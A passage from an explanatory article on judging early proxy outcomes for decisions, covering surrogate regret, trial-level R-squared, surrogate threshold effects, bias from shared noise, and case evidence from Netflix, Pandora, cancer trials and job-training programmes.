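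The index policy in the Boston Globe study may therefore disagree with the policy trained on 18-month revenue either because the index misses part of the discount's effect or because the 18-month policy has fitted noise. The fairest test of each policy is the revenue it produces among subscribers whose data were not used to train it. The researchers made that comparison, but with too few discounts for a precise answer.

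### Measuring a proxy by its decisions

Instead of asking how well a proxy predicts the target, a team can measure how well the resulting rule performs on the target. Xu and colleagues propose three measures, each of which allows for a limit on how many people can be treated:

- Surrogate regret is the target outcome lost compared with the best rule that uses the same number of places.
- Surrogate gain is the improvement over treating nobody.
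- Surrogate efficiency is the improvement over giving out the same number of places at random.

For Amina and Boris, with one place available, the regret is 3, the gain is 1 and the efficiency is −1.5. A team that looked only at the gain would conclude that the proxy was useful, although choosing between them by coin toss would have done better.

The calculation needs past data on the action, X and the target, and data on the action, X and the proxy. The two datasets can cover different people, so a small, slow study could supply the target while a larger, faster one supplied the proxy. Like the check that compares averages by action, the calculation needs target data for every action, so a team can't use it on an action it has just introduced.

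Xu and colleagues applied the measures to a public dataset of 25 million users from the advertising company Criteo, which had randomly withheld advertisements from some users. The target was a purchase, which 0.23% of users made. The two proxies were a visit to the advertiser's website and exposure to the advertisement.

One version of the analysis limited the advertisement to 5% of users and used a random forest, a machine-learning method, to choose them by the predicted effect on visits. This rule produced 42 more purchases per 100,000 users than showing no advertisements, and 38 more than choosing users at random. A rule trained on purchases produced 20 more than the rule based on visits.

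Xu and colleagues describe the regret as small in every version they tried. It is small in absolute terms, but the 20 lost purchases are 32% of the 62 that the purchase-trained rule gained. Across four machine-learning methods and both proxies, the proxy-trained rules lost between 17% and 32% of the gain when 5% of users could be assigned the advertisement, and between 7% and 15% when 20% could. One would expect this pattern if the proxies mostly identify users who benefit but rank them imperfectly.

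The true losses could be larger, because the best possible rule is unknown and the researchers had to estimate it from purchases, which are rare and therefore noisy. The comparison between proxies was also inconclusive, since which one was better on these measures changed with the machine-learning method and the number of places.

### When early and late results both matter

So far, the early outcome has mattered only as a stand-in for the target. Sometimes it is also a goal. Wu and colleagues give the example of job training, where participants may earn less at first and more later. A policy trained only on later income would ignore how much hardship people can bear in the meantime. They therefore choose the rule that maximises

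V(π; S) + λ × V(π; Y),

where λ is the weight on the late outcome. The best rule gives the action to people for whom τ_S(X) + λ × τ_Y(X) is positive, where τ_S(X) is the effect on the early outcome.

Suppose a year of language classes reduces the time every newcomer works in the first year by 2 months. Over the next two years, it adds 3 months of work for people with little schooling and 1 month for the others. If all months count equally (λ = 1), people with little schooling gain a month overall and the others lose one, so only the first group should attend. Nobody should attend if later months count for less than two thirds as much as early ones, and everybody should if they count for more than twice as much.

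The weight is a value judgement that outcome data can't determine. A service may find it easier to set a minimum, such as a required level of early employment, and then maximise the late outcome. Wu and colleagues treat this as another way of expressing the weighted sum, with a suitable λ.

The two approaches can differ when a policy must always pick a single action rather than randomize. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026), which deals with multiple rewards in general, gives an example with three actions. Treated as early and late results, their rewards are (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.25, 0.25). If the early result must average at least 0.25, the best single action is the third. But no value of λ makes that action the best choice, because tossing a coin between the other two yields (0.25, 0.5) on average, which is just as good early and twice as good late. The paper's method identifies every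 action that could be part of a best compromise of this kind, so a decision-maker can see the available trade-offs before choosing a weight.

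## R-squared between treatment effects across trials

A team with many past experiments can test a proxy by comparing actions instead of people. For each experiment, the team estimates the action's effects on the early outcome and on the target, and plots the two effects as a single point. The R-squared of a line fitted through these points is the effect-level R-squared, which medical researchers call trial-level R-squared. It is more relevant to choosing an action than an R-squared across people is.

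### Two levels in one model

Statisticians often estimate both kinds of R-squared together, using a model that Marc Buyse and colleagues published in 2000. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* gives a version for a yes-or-no target. For numerical outcomes, the model for person j in trial i is

S_ij = μ_S + m_i + (α + a_i) × A_ij + ε_ij

Y_ij = μ_Y + n_i + (β + b_i) × A_ij + δ_ij.

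The average treatment effect over all trials is α on the early outcome and β on the target. In trial i, the effects differ from those averages by a_i and b_i. m_i and n_i account for untreated people doing better in some trials than in others, and ε_ij and δ_ij are the remaining differences between people. The individual-level R-squared is the squared correlation between ε and δ. In the simplest version, which leaves out m_i and n_i, the effect-level R-squared is the squared correlation between a and b.

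Either figure can be high while the other is low. Suppose five trials each compare a different town with the coast. People vary as they did in the earlier example where the R-squared was 0.90, so the R-squared among people in the same town is again 0.91.

| Trial | Effect on early score | Effect on later score | R-squared among people in the same town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.91 |
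| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.91 |

Across the five trials, the R-squared between the two columns of effects is 0.09. The 0.91 would be the same with any other set of later effects.

Cancer trials show a milder version of this gap. They usually use progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, as a proxy for overall survival, the time until death from any cause. For chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* (Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues, 2024) reports a patient-level correlation of 0.97 between progression-free survival at two years and overall survival at five. The R-squared between treatment effects on the two outcomes was only 0.56.

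### Cut-offs for a valid proxy

The best-known cut-offs come from *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) by IQWiG, the German institute that assesses how much patients benefit from treatments. They apply to the 95% confidence interval for R, the correlation between effects. If the lower limit in a reliable study is 0.85 or above (an R-squared of 0.72), IQWiG treats the proxy as valid. If the upper limit is 0.7 or below (an R-squared of 0.49), it treats the proxy as invalid. Otherwise, it considers the proxy's validity unclear.

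The biomarker-surrogacy schema combines the statistics with other evidence. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, who developed the schema, apply it to blood pressure in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (2012). A proxy can earn up to three points in each of four areas: study design, the importance of the target outcome, statistical strength, and how widely the result applies. To count as valid, it needs at least nine points in total and at least two in every area. The top statistical score requires an effect-level R-squared of about 0.6, and the scores they gave blood pressure imply that the cutoff for two points is between 0.37 and 0.41. An R-squared of 0.6 means an R of 0.77, which IQWiG would call unclear.

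Critics object that such thresholds are arbitrary. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) calls IQWiG's values arbitrary but a useful rule of thumb. IQWiG acknowledges that no threshold is generally accepted, and *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agencies that decide which treatments to fund still have no international consensus. The rating of a result therefore depends on the scale. The leukaemia R-squared of 0.56 is "good" on the scale that *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* (Mauguen, Pignon and colleagues, 2013) used for lung cancer, but the corresponding R of 0.75 falls in IQWiG's unclear range.

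Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, summarise a deeper objection from Gail and colleagues. Unless the effect-level R-squared is exactly 1, some uncertainty about a new action's effect on the target remains however many people take part in the new trial. If the trial measured the target directly, adding participants could bring that uncertainty as close to zero as needed. A decision-maker can't tell from an R-squared below 1 whether the remaining uncertainty is small enough for the decision.

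### The surrogate threshold effect

The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the early outcome that predicts a non-zero effect on the target. To find it, analysts draw a 95% prediction band around the line fitted to past trials. The band shows where a new trial's effect on the target should fall, given its effect on the early outcome. The threshold is the effect on the early outcome at which the lower edge of the band crosses zero.

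Suppose past trials are numerous enough to establish the line and the scatter around it precisely. If the line has intercept c and slope d, and true effects on the target scatter around it with standard deviation σ, the threshold is

(1.96 × σ − c) / d.

Suppose that, for the placement service, each extra percentage point of employment at day 90 predicts 0.1 extra months of work over three years, with an intercept of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 months around the line. The threshold, which is the smallest day-90 effect whose 95% prediction band excludes zero, is then 1.96 × 0.5 / 0.1, or 9.8 percentage points. With few past trials, the line itself is uncertain, which widens the band and raises the threshold.

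This is more useful for a decision than a cut-off on R-squared, because R-squared also depends on how much the early effects of past actions varied. In this example, the effect-level R-squared would be 0.80 if those early effects had a standard deviation of 10 points, and 0.50 if they had a standard deviation of 5 points. The line, the scatter around it and the threshold are the same in both cases, so a new action that raises early employment by 15 points is equally likely to improve the later outcome.

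R-squared also doesn't depend on where the line crosses zero. If the later effects in the five invented trials had been −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the R-squared would be a perfect 1, yet in two of the five towns the treatment would harm people while improving their early scores. The threshold would show this, because the early effects in those two towns would be below 3, where the line crosses zero. A team whose action is costly can instead set the threshold at the early effect that predicts the smallest later effect that would justify the cost.

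The early effect of a new action is an estimate, so IQWiG compares its confidence interval with the threshold. Suppose a town raises early employment by 13 points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 17. The interval includes values below the threshold of 9.8, so the result isn't proof of a later benefit. The 80% interval, from about 10.4 to 15.6, lies entirely above the threshold, so IQWiG would accept the result as an "indication" of benefit, a weaker category than proof, if the validation study were highly reliable.

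A threshold can be useful even when R-squared is modest. Across 17 trials of blood-pressure drugs, for example, the R-squared between effects on systolic pressure and effects on strokes was only 0.37. The threshold was 7.4 mmHg, or 7.1 after correction for measurement error. A drug that lowers systolic pressure by 12 mmHg more than placebo should therefore prevent strokes, if it resembles the drugs in those trials. Lassere and colleagues found no threshold for deaths from cardiovascular disease or deaths from any cause.

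An effect below the threshold does not prove that the treatment has a benefit, but it does not rule one out. In one of the 17 trials, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 5.9 mmHg, and patients who took it had 26% fewer strokes.

Lassere and colleagues also argue that the threshold is less sensitive than R-squared to assumptions about measurement error. As they assumed more error in the systolic readings, R-squared rose from 0.37 to 0.61, while the threshold fell only from 7.4 to 5.9 mmHg. The diastolic results support the claim less well, because the threshold fell by more than half, from 2.6 to 1.2 mmHg, as R-squared rose from 0.58 to 0.96.

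Kemp and Prasad object that researchers try many thresholds until one appears to work by chance. This is a fair criticism of a study that searches for a cut-off, such as a five-month gain in progression-free survival. It applies less to a threshold calculated from a single prediction band, although researchers still choose which trials to include.

### The record for progression-free survival

Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, found 91 studies that had assessed this proxy. Of the 47 that concluded it was valid, only 24 reported an R-squared of at least 0.6 between treatment effects, eight relied on other correlations, and 15 gave no quantitative support. An earlier review that Kemp and Prasad cite covered 65 pairings of a proxy with survival in various cancers. The correlation between treatment effects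 was 0.7 or lower in 34 of them and 0.85 or higher in only 15.

More recent results also vary widely. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* (2026) covers treatments aimed at tumours that have spread to only a few places. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (2026) considers a later proxy in breast cancer, the time until the disease has also progressed on the next treatment. The table lists these results with the older ones for lung cancer and those for the blood cancers that Simon and colleagues review.

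| Cancer | Trials | Effect-level R-squared with overall survival |
|---|---|---|
| Locally advanced lung cancer, four treatment comparisons | 6 to 15 each | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Cancer with few metastases | 18 | 0.64 |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | up to 21 | 0.56 |
| Breast cancer, using progression on the next treatment | 15 | 0.51 |
| Follicular lymphoma | 22 | 0.15 |

The time between progression and death probably explains some of this variation. In the lung cancer trials, median progression-free survival was about 8 months and median overall survival about 14, which left little time for anything else to affect survival. People with follicular lymphoma often live for many years after progression, and effective later treatments can offset a difference between the initial treatments.

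Overlap between the two outcomes also raises the R-squared values, because a death without earlier progression counts as an event in both. The lung cancer values come from complete follow-up, which would not be available for an early decision. When Mauguen and colleagues used two-year progression-free survival to predict five-year overall survival, the R-squared ranged from 0.75 to 0.95.

The breast cancer result weakened in a similar check. Across nine trials, the researchers compared the originally reported effects on the proxy with effects on survival after longer follow-up. The R-squared fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and the confidence interval for the correlation included zero.

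Even when treatment effects on an early outcome strongly predict effects on an intermediate outcome, they may not strongly predict effects on survival. In follicular lymphoma, effects on complete remission at 30 months predicted effects on progression-free survival with an R-squared of 0.88 across 13 trials. But effects on progression-free survival barely predicted effects on overall survival.

A decision based on the proxy alone may have to be reversed, as happened with bevacizumab. American regulators approved the drug for metastatic breast cancer in 2008, after a trial in which it extended progression-free survival by 5.9 months. Later trials found a smaller gain in progression-free survival and no gain in overall survival, and the regulators withdrew the approval in 2011.

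### Few trials and new kinds of action

Each trial contributes only one point, so even a large body of research may yield an imprecise R-squared. The table shows how extreme an estimated correlation must be to meet IQWiG's standards. It uses the usual approximation for the confidence interval of a correlation and assumes that each trial measured its effects without error.

| Number of trials | Estimated R needed to show validity | Estimated R needed to show invalidity |
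|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 or higher | −0.48 or lower |
| 10 | 0.96 or higher | 0.13 or lower |
| 20 | 0.94 or higher | 0.37 or lower |
| 50 | 0.91 or higher | 0.52 or lower |

With five trials, almost any result leaves the proxy's validity unclear. The breast cancer estimate of 0.51 had a confidence interval equivalent to an R-squared between 0.04 and 0.80.

The threshold approach needs less data, but still a lot. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated a good proxy. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, and treatments that cut the rates of both progression and death by 30%, the threshold approach reached what IQWiG calls "proof" only about 40% of the time. The correlation approach did worse in every scenario they tried. Both researchers work for a drug company and suggest that less conservative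 standards might help. Looser standards would accept more bad proxies as well as more good ones, and the abstract reports no results for bad ones.

When few trials are available, researchers sometimes treat each hospital in a trial as a separate data point. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis of intervention studies with time‐to‐event outcomes* (2020) describes this approach, which requires detailed data. It produces more data points, but each is noisier because it is based on fewer patients.

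A narrow prediction band still applies only to actions like those in the past trials. Taylor and colleagues note that lowering LDL cholesterol predicts fewer cardiovascular deaths for statins, but is less predictive for fibrates, another class of drug. Mauguen and colleagues warn against extending their lung cancer results, which cover chemotherapy and radiotherapy, to drugs that target specific molecules. Sigerson and colleagues report that workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate index works only within one class of experiment. An index built from experiments on notifications could be very misleading for a change to a ranking algorithm.

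Even within a class, the trials with long-term results may be unrepresentative. Platforms usually end an experiment early if its effect is very large in either direction, and they are especially quick to stop obvious failures, so they have little evidence about whether the proxy works as well for harmful changes as for helpful ones. In medicine, Kemp and Prasad cite five reviews that searched exhaustively for trials but could obtain data from only 352 of the 684 relevant ones.

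A high effect-level R-squared also does not show that the proxy causes the target. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that a proxy may be useful for prediction even if it does not lie on the causal path from the treatment to the target. A new action could then change the proxy through a different mechanism, without the usual effect on the target.

### Noise that both estimates share

The effect-level R-squared can also be high when the actions had no effect. As in the comparison of averages by action, the estimates for the early and later outcomes come from the same people, so a chance surplus of employable newcomers in one group shifts both.

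Write each estimated effect as the true effect plus an error. With many trials, the slope of the line tends towards

(covariance of the true effects + covariance of the errors) / (variance of the true early effects + variance of the early errors).

If no action has any effect, the estimated effects contain only error. Their slope then equals the slope across people in the same group, and the effect-level R-squared equals the individual-level one. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this with placebo experiments, which a team can create by randomly reshuffling the treatment labels in its existing data, so that any relationship between the estimated effects must come from noise.

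Noise can make a real relationship appear with the opposite sign. Suppose many experiments each compare two towns, and in every experiment the true effect on the later score is equal in size and opposite in sign to the true effect on the early score. Suppose also that the true early effects have a variance of 0.05 across experiments, and that people vary as they do in the five invented trials.

| People in each group | Slope of the fitted line | Effect-level R-squared |
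|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.60 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | −0.43 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | −0.92 | 0.85 |
| True effects | −1 | 1 |

With 1,000 people in each group, the proxy appears to predict the direction of a treatment's effect on the later outcome correctly, when in fact it always predicts the wrong direction. Running more experiments of the same size would only make the team more certain of the wrong slope.

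In cancer screening, Prentice discussed using advanced-cancer diagnoses in place of deaths, and recent studies have supported this by regressing estimated effects on one outcome against estimated effects on the other across trials. Long, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, simulated sets of ten trials, each with 20,000 people per group, in which screening affected neither outcome. The regression still found a statistically significant relationship in 94% of the sets, with an average slope of 0.93. The researchers also proved that the errors in the two estimated effects are positively correlated whenever late-stage cancers are deadlier than early-stage ones, which they almost always are.

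In a more varied set of simulated trials, some kinds of screening reduced late-stage diagnoses, some reduced deaths, some did both and some did neither. The true slope was zero, but the average estimate was 0.46. Raising the number of people per group to 100,000 reduced the average estimate to 0.12. The common practice of giving larger trials more weight does not reduce this bias when the trials are all the same size.

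Long and colleagues re-examined four ovarian cancer trials in which the reported correlation between treatment effects was 0.99. In two of them, the data were compatible with no effect on either outcome, and in a third, with no effect on deaths. The fourth recorded only 27 deaths from the cancer. Four such trials provide little evidence about the proxy, despite the near-perfect correlation.

The same problem casts doubt on much of the evidence for progression-free survival. Belin and colleagues found 49 studies that reported an R-squared between treatment effects, and 44 of them used a weighted regression, which does not correct for shared noise. The lung cancer analysis also used one. Its trials of locally advanced disease averaged fewer than 200 patients, and the individual-level R-squared was between 0.77 and 0.85, so noise alone could have produced an effect-level R-squared of roughly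 0.8. That makes the reported 0.89 to 0.97 less impressive.

Mauguen and colleagues checked their predictions by leaving out one trial at a time, and the observed survival effect fell within the 95% prediction interval in 62 of 65 cases. But this check cannot detect the problem caused by shared noise, because the omitted trial's two estimates share noise too.

### Removing the shared noise

Running larger experiments is the simplest way to reduce the influence of noise, but few teams can make them ten or a hundred times bigger. Using only the experiments with the strongest effects also helps, but the fitted line then depends on unusual actions and may not hold for ordinary ones.

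Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. An analyst can calculate the covariance of the errors from individual data, which show how strongly the two outcomes vary together within each group. In the example with 1,000 people per group, the estimated effects on the two outcomes have a covariance of 0.15, and the estimated early effects have a variance of 0.25. The errors contribute 0.20 to each. Subtracting this leaves a covariance of −0.05 and a variance of 0.05, which gives the correct slope of −1.

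Medical statisticians usually account for estimation error and its correlation between outcomes with a two-stage version of the model by Buyse and colleagues, and an ISPOR task force on health economics recommends models that account for both. These models are harder to use than a simple regression. Sofeu and Rondeau report that the two-stage model often fails to produce an estimate, and offer software for a one-stage alternative. Published trial reports also rarely give the figures needed to calculate the correlation between the errors, so Long and colleagues had to try a range of plausible values.

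Taylor and colleagues describe a Bayesian analysis of 66 kidney-disease trials in which treatment effects on the rate of decline in kidney function over three years predicted effects on later kidney outcomes with an R-squared of 0.97 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.00). Part of that agreement arises because the two measures overlap, since the later outcome included severe loss of kidney function as well as dialysis and transplants.

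Splitting each experiment in two avoids having to model the noise:

1. Randomly divide the people in each experiment into two halves, each with treated and untreated people.
2. Estimate the effects on both outcomes separately in each half.
3. Across experiments, compare the early effect from one half with the target effect from the other.

Both halves have the same true effects but contain different people, so their errors are unrelated. If chance puts too many employable newcomers in the inland group of one half, that doesn't make the same imbalance more likely in the other.

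Splitting alone gets the sign right but makes the slope too shallow, because the early effects are still noisy. With 1,000 people per group before the split, regressing the later effects from one half on the early effects from the other gives a slope of −0.11. To recover the true slope, the analyst can use the early effects from both halves:

slope = Cov(early effect in half 1, target effect in half 2) / Cov(early effect in half 1, early effect in half 2).

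In the example, this is −0.05 / 0.05 = −1. The corresponding effect-level R-squared is the square of that numerator divided by the product of two covariances, one between the early effects in the two halves and the other between the target effects in the two halves.

This approach requires many experiments. With 100 experiments of this size, the covariance of −0.05 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so the team could not be confident even of its sign. With 1,000 experiments, the standard error would be about 0.015. Even large platforms run few experiments long enough to record the target. An index with several early outcomes requires even more experiments, because a regression across experiments cannot estimate more weights than there are experiments.

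## Whether early and late results lead to the same decision

A team can use past experiments to check whether early and late results lead to the same decision about launching a change. For each experiment that ran long enough to produce both results, the team applies its launch rule once to the early result and once to the late one. Decision agreement is the share of these experiments in which the two decisions match. Unlike R-squared, it depends on the size of an effect only when the size changes the decision.

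A biased proxy can therefore pass the test. If the team launches whatever has a positive effect, a proxy that halves every effect but keeps its sign leads to the same decisions. A proxy with a perfect effect-level R-squared can still fail, as in the earlier example, where early scores improved in two of the five towns but people there were harmed.

### High agreement when most actions do little

Companies often launch a change only if its effect is positive and statistically significant, and most changes don't meet that standard. This makes agreement easy to achieve. Suppose no experiment has any effect and the two metrics are unrelated. Each metric still has a 5% chance of a significant result, split evenly between gains and losses, so the two metrics lead to the same conclusion with probability

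0.95² + 2 × 0.025² ≈ 0.90.

A worthless proxy would thus agree with the target 90% of the time. It is fairer to compare the proxy with a rule that never launches anything. Precision and recall are also useful to report. Precision is the share of launches based on early results that the late results also support, and recall is the share of launches supported by the late results that would also have been made using the early ones.

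The agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, regardless of its size. Suppose one of 100 changes raises the target by 10 units, another raises it by 1, and the rest do nothing. A proxy that selects only the small improvement leads to the right decision in 99 cases and gains 1 unit. A proxy that selects the large improvement and five useless changes leads to the right decision in 94 cases and gains 10 units.

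Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, therefore score a launch rule by how much the target would have risen if the rule had decided every past experiment. Suppose the true effects on S and Y are jointly normal and centred on zero, and the team launches every change with a positive estimated effect on S. The average gain per experiment is then

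0.4 × Cov(true effect on S, true effect on Y) / sd(estimated effect on S).

This formula does not include the correlation between S and Y across people, but that correlation can distort a simple tally of past gains, because chance variation among the same users affects both the choice of what to launch and the measured benefit. In the earlier example with 1,000 people per group and late effects equal and opposite to the early ones, launching based on the early estimate loses 0.04 points per experiment, but the simple tally shows a gain of 0.12.

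Chou and colleagues avoid this by using some of the users to choose what to launch and the rest to measure the target. They applied the method to 123 past Netflix experiments and estimated that a new launch rule, which Netflix adopted, would increase the total gain by 33%.

### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared early and late decisions in 200 Netflix experiments, which tested 1,098 changes to personalisation algorithms. They used a surrogate index to predict the average of a daily measure over the first 63 days from its values on each of the first 14 days. They then classified each change as significantly positive, significantly negative or neither. The index and the measured average led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time.

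This is good evidence that two weeks of data can support decisions about the two-month effects of this kind of change. The index was also close to the direct estimate on average, and relying on it would not have led to the launch of any change that was significantly harmful at two months.

For comparison with the 95%, even a rule that launched nothing would have made the right launch decision at least 79% of the time, because about 79% of the changes had no significant effect at two months. The index had a precision of 79% and a recall of 65%. For every 100 changes a team would have launched using the two-month results, it would have launched about 82 using the index, of which 65 would have been among the 100 and 17 would not.

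The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent. About 86.5% of the changes had no significant effect on the index, compared with 79% on the direct measure. The two must therefore have given different results for at least 7.5% of the changes, which would limit agreement to 92.5%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worthwhile despite the missed launches. With a recall of 65%, a company would need about 53% more tests to achieve the same total gain, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. The argument assumes that the additional ideas are as good as existing ones, that gains from different changes add up, and that extra tests cost almost nothing.

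The index and the two-month result agree partly because they come from the same users and the first 14 days make up 22% of the target period. But the two-month result is also an estimate, so the index may have been right in some cases where they disagreed.

### What experts at other platforms found

The August 2026 report by Sigerson and colleagues on their workshop of platform experts is similarly favourable. Most participants did not consider changes of sign between short-run and long-run effects a common problem. They thought that publications exaggerate how often reversals happen, because reversals are more interesting. Researchers at Microsoft, for example, could not find any experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. At Pinterest, a badging feature raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after launch and still raised it by 2.5%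 in the long run.

Participants also found it hard to find a proxy that did better than the early version of the target metric, such as seven-day activity when the target is activity over six months. They mostly judged a proxy by whether it led to consistent decisions, which Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge may be a less demanding standard than accuracy. Participants from two organisations reported that indices built from observational data led to mostly the same launch decisions as the long-run outcomes, although participants generally expected such indices to be biased.

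The early version works less well when the target has no natural short-run equivalent. An experiment that lasts less than a month can't measure monthly active users, and travel bookings may be too rare to be informative over a few days.

These experts have seen far more experiments than outsiders can, so their agreement is useful evidence. The public evidence is more limited. The report cites only five items, including the Netflix study, to show that reversals are rare, and it describes systematic evidence as scarce. Microsoft's criterion is also hard to meet, because small effects are rarely significant at both times. Participants added that companies' own checks often have too little statistical power to detect a misleading index.

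### Where the sign does change

Sigerson and colleagues say reversals are more common with aggressive monetisation in games, changes to content quality, and some pricing experiments.

In one example of a quality change, Facebook randomly assigned some users to a feed that gave less weight to signals of content quality, such as those that identify clickbait. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active.

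YouTube made a change in the opposite direction, lowering the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. A team looking only at early activity would have rejected YouTube's change and removed Facebook's quality signals.

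Facebook saw the same pattern when it began sending only relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. In another experiment, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like greater engagement, but they gradually came back less often.

The report gives no figures for monetisation, but arithmetic shows how a reversal can occur. Suppose a game pushes players harder to spend, which raises revenue per player by 10% but causes an extra 2% of the remaining players to leave each month. Monthly revenue is higher at first, but after five months it is lower than it would have been without the change.

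Airbnb found that the sign of a pricing effect could change because of "lead-day bias", which concerns the time between a booking and the stay. For example, a higher price might deter people who book months ahead, but the same nights might later sell to travellers willing to pay more. A short experiment would count the lost early bookings and end before the later sales.

### Advertising on Pandora

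An early result can also have the right sign and still lead to the wrong decision. Pandora, an internet radio service, varied the number of advertisements that almost 35 million listeners heard and kept them in the same groups for 21 months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and 0.07% by the end. The effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months.

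One extra advertisement per hour was an increase of about 28%, which would reduce listening by about 0.6% based on the early figure and about 2% based on the final one. If the revenue from the extra advertisement justified losing up to 1% of listening, the company would add it after a one-month experiment but not after a 21-month one.

How long an experiment needs to run also depends on the outcome. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. The effect on listening once again took over a year to stabilise, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

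Goli and colleagues also tested whether the company could have learned the long-run effect without an experiment. They applied several standard observational methods to data on the 18 million listeners in the control group, who heard different amounts of advertising for reasons such as advertisers' demand.

| Method | Change in listening hours per extra advertisement an hour |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
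| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Adjusted for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% |
| Using differences in average advertising between regions and age groups | −11.5% |

Every observational method exaggerated the loss, and adjusting for more characteristics made the error worse. One likely reason is that Pandora limits how often a person hears the same advertisement. People who listen for many hours use up the available advertisements, so longer listening leads to fewer advertisements per hour, and fewer advertisements per hour also lead to longer listening.

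The observational methods implied that more advertising would reduce paid subscriptions to the ad-free version, but the experiment showed an increase.

These were estimates of the effect of advertising, so they don't directly test a surrogate index. But an index fitted to past records also depends on comparing people who differ in ways the records don't show, and Sigerson and colleagues cite the Pandora results as a reason to expect bias.

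### Job-training programmes

Governments have also used early outcomes to manage employment programmes. Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), an American training programme, officials judged local centres by employment and pay when participants left and 13 weeks later. The second measurement came after almost the same delay as the 90-day job report in refugee resettlement.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, compared these measures with results from a randomised trial at 16 centres. They divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as schooling and recent work, then tested whether groups with better early outcomes gained more from the programme over 18 or 30 months.

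The analysis compared four early measures with four long-run effects, separately for men and women, making 32 comparisons. The R-squared never exceeded 0.125. In 20 of the 32, the relationship was negative: groups with better early outcomes had smaller long-run gains. Only one relationship was significant at the 5% level, and it was negative. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 32, so the data show little sign of a relationship in either direction.

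The small groups made the estimated effects noisy, which lowers R-squared even when a real relationship exists. The study also compared the programme's long-run effects with the level of participants' early outcomes, not with the programme's effects on those outcomes. It is therefore evidence against using early success to decide whom to admit, but it doesn't contradict the success of the six-quarter surrogate index in the Californian trial.

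Heckman and colleagues use invented numbers to show how early measures can also lead a centre to choose the wrong service.

| | Classroom training: early score | Classroom training: long-run gain | Job-search help: early score | Job-search help: long-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Group B | 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

A centre that wants the largest long-run gains gives group A classroom training and group B job-search help. A centre that wants the highest early scores gives everyone job-search help, so each person in group A gains 60 less in the long run than with classroom training. The second centre could not detect this loss from its records, which would show the same early score and the same gain for both groups.

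The researchers found six other studies of the same question. Four had similarly discouraging results and two were mixed. The most favourable study covered a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, and every early measure had the expected relationship with effects on earnings. Participants had similar backgrounds and received the same training. Heckman and colleagues add that the participants probably did little further training afterwards, and such training would have reduced their early earnings.

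### Nine development trials

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested surrogate indices on nine randomised trials of programmes in low- and middle-income countries, including cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy. The final outcomes came 5 to 20 years later. For each trial, the researchers fitted an index to the control group, used it to predict long-run outcomes in both groups, and compared the predicted effect with the actual one.

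The actual effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations, and the main version of the index underestimated them by an average of 0.05. Errors tended to be larger for larger effects. On average, the predicted effect rose by only 0.3 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of actual effect.

An index with this bias could still often lead to the same decision as the later outcome. Its standard errors were about half as large as those of the direct estimates. An estimate half as large with half the standard error is about as likely to be statistically significant, so a funder who asked only whether a programme had a positive effect might often reach the same conclusion from either. A funder who required an effect of at least 0.08 standard deviations would accept the average programme based on its actual effect but reject it based on the index. Bernard and colleagues don't report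 how often decisions would have agreed.

They tested whether better prediction reduced the bias. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92, or an R-squared of almost zero to 0.85. They compared indices within the same trial and estimated that moving from no correlation to a perfect one would change the bias by −0.006 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.013. Even the favourable end of the range implied by that standard error would remove less than half of the average error.

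The researchers suggest that the indices missed some of the ways the programmes affected people. They also point out that the predicted outcomes varied much less than the actual ones. This is weaker evidence of bias, since the same is true in the earlier example with an R-squared of 0.10, where the index is exactly right.

### Why the evidence differs

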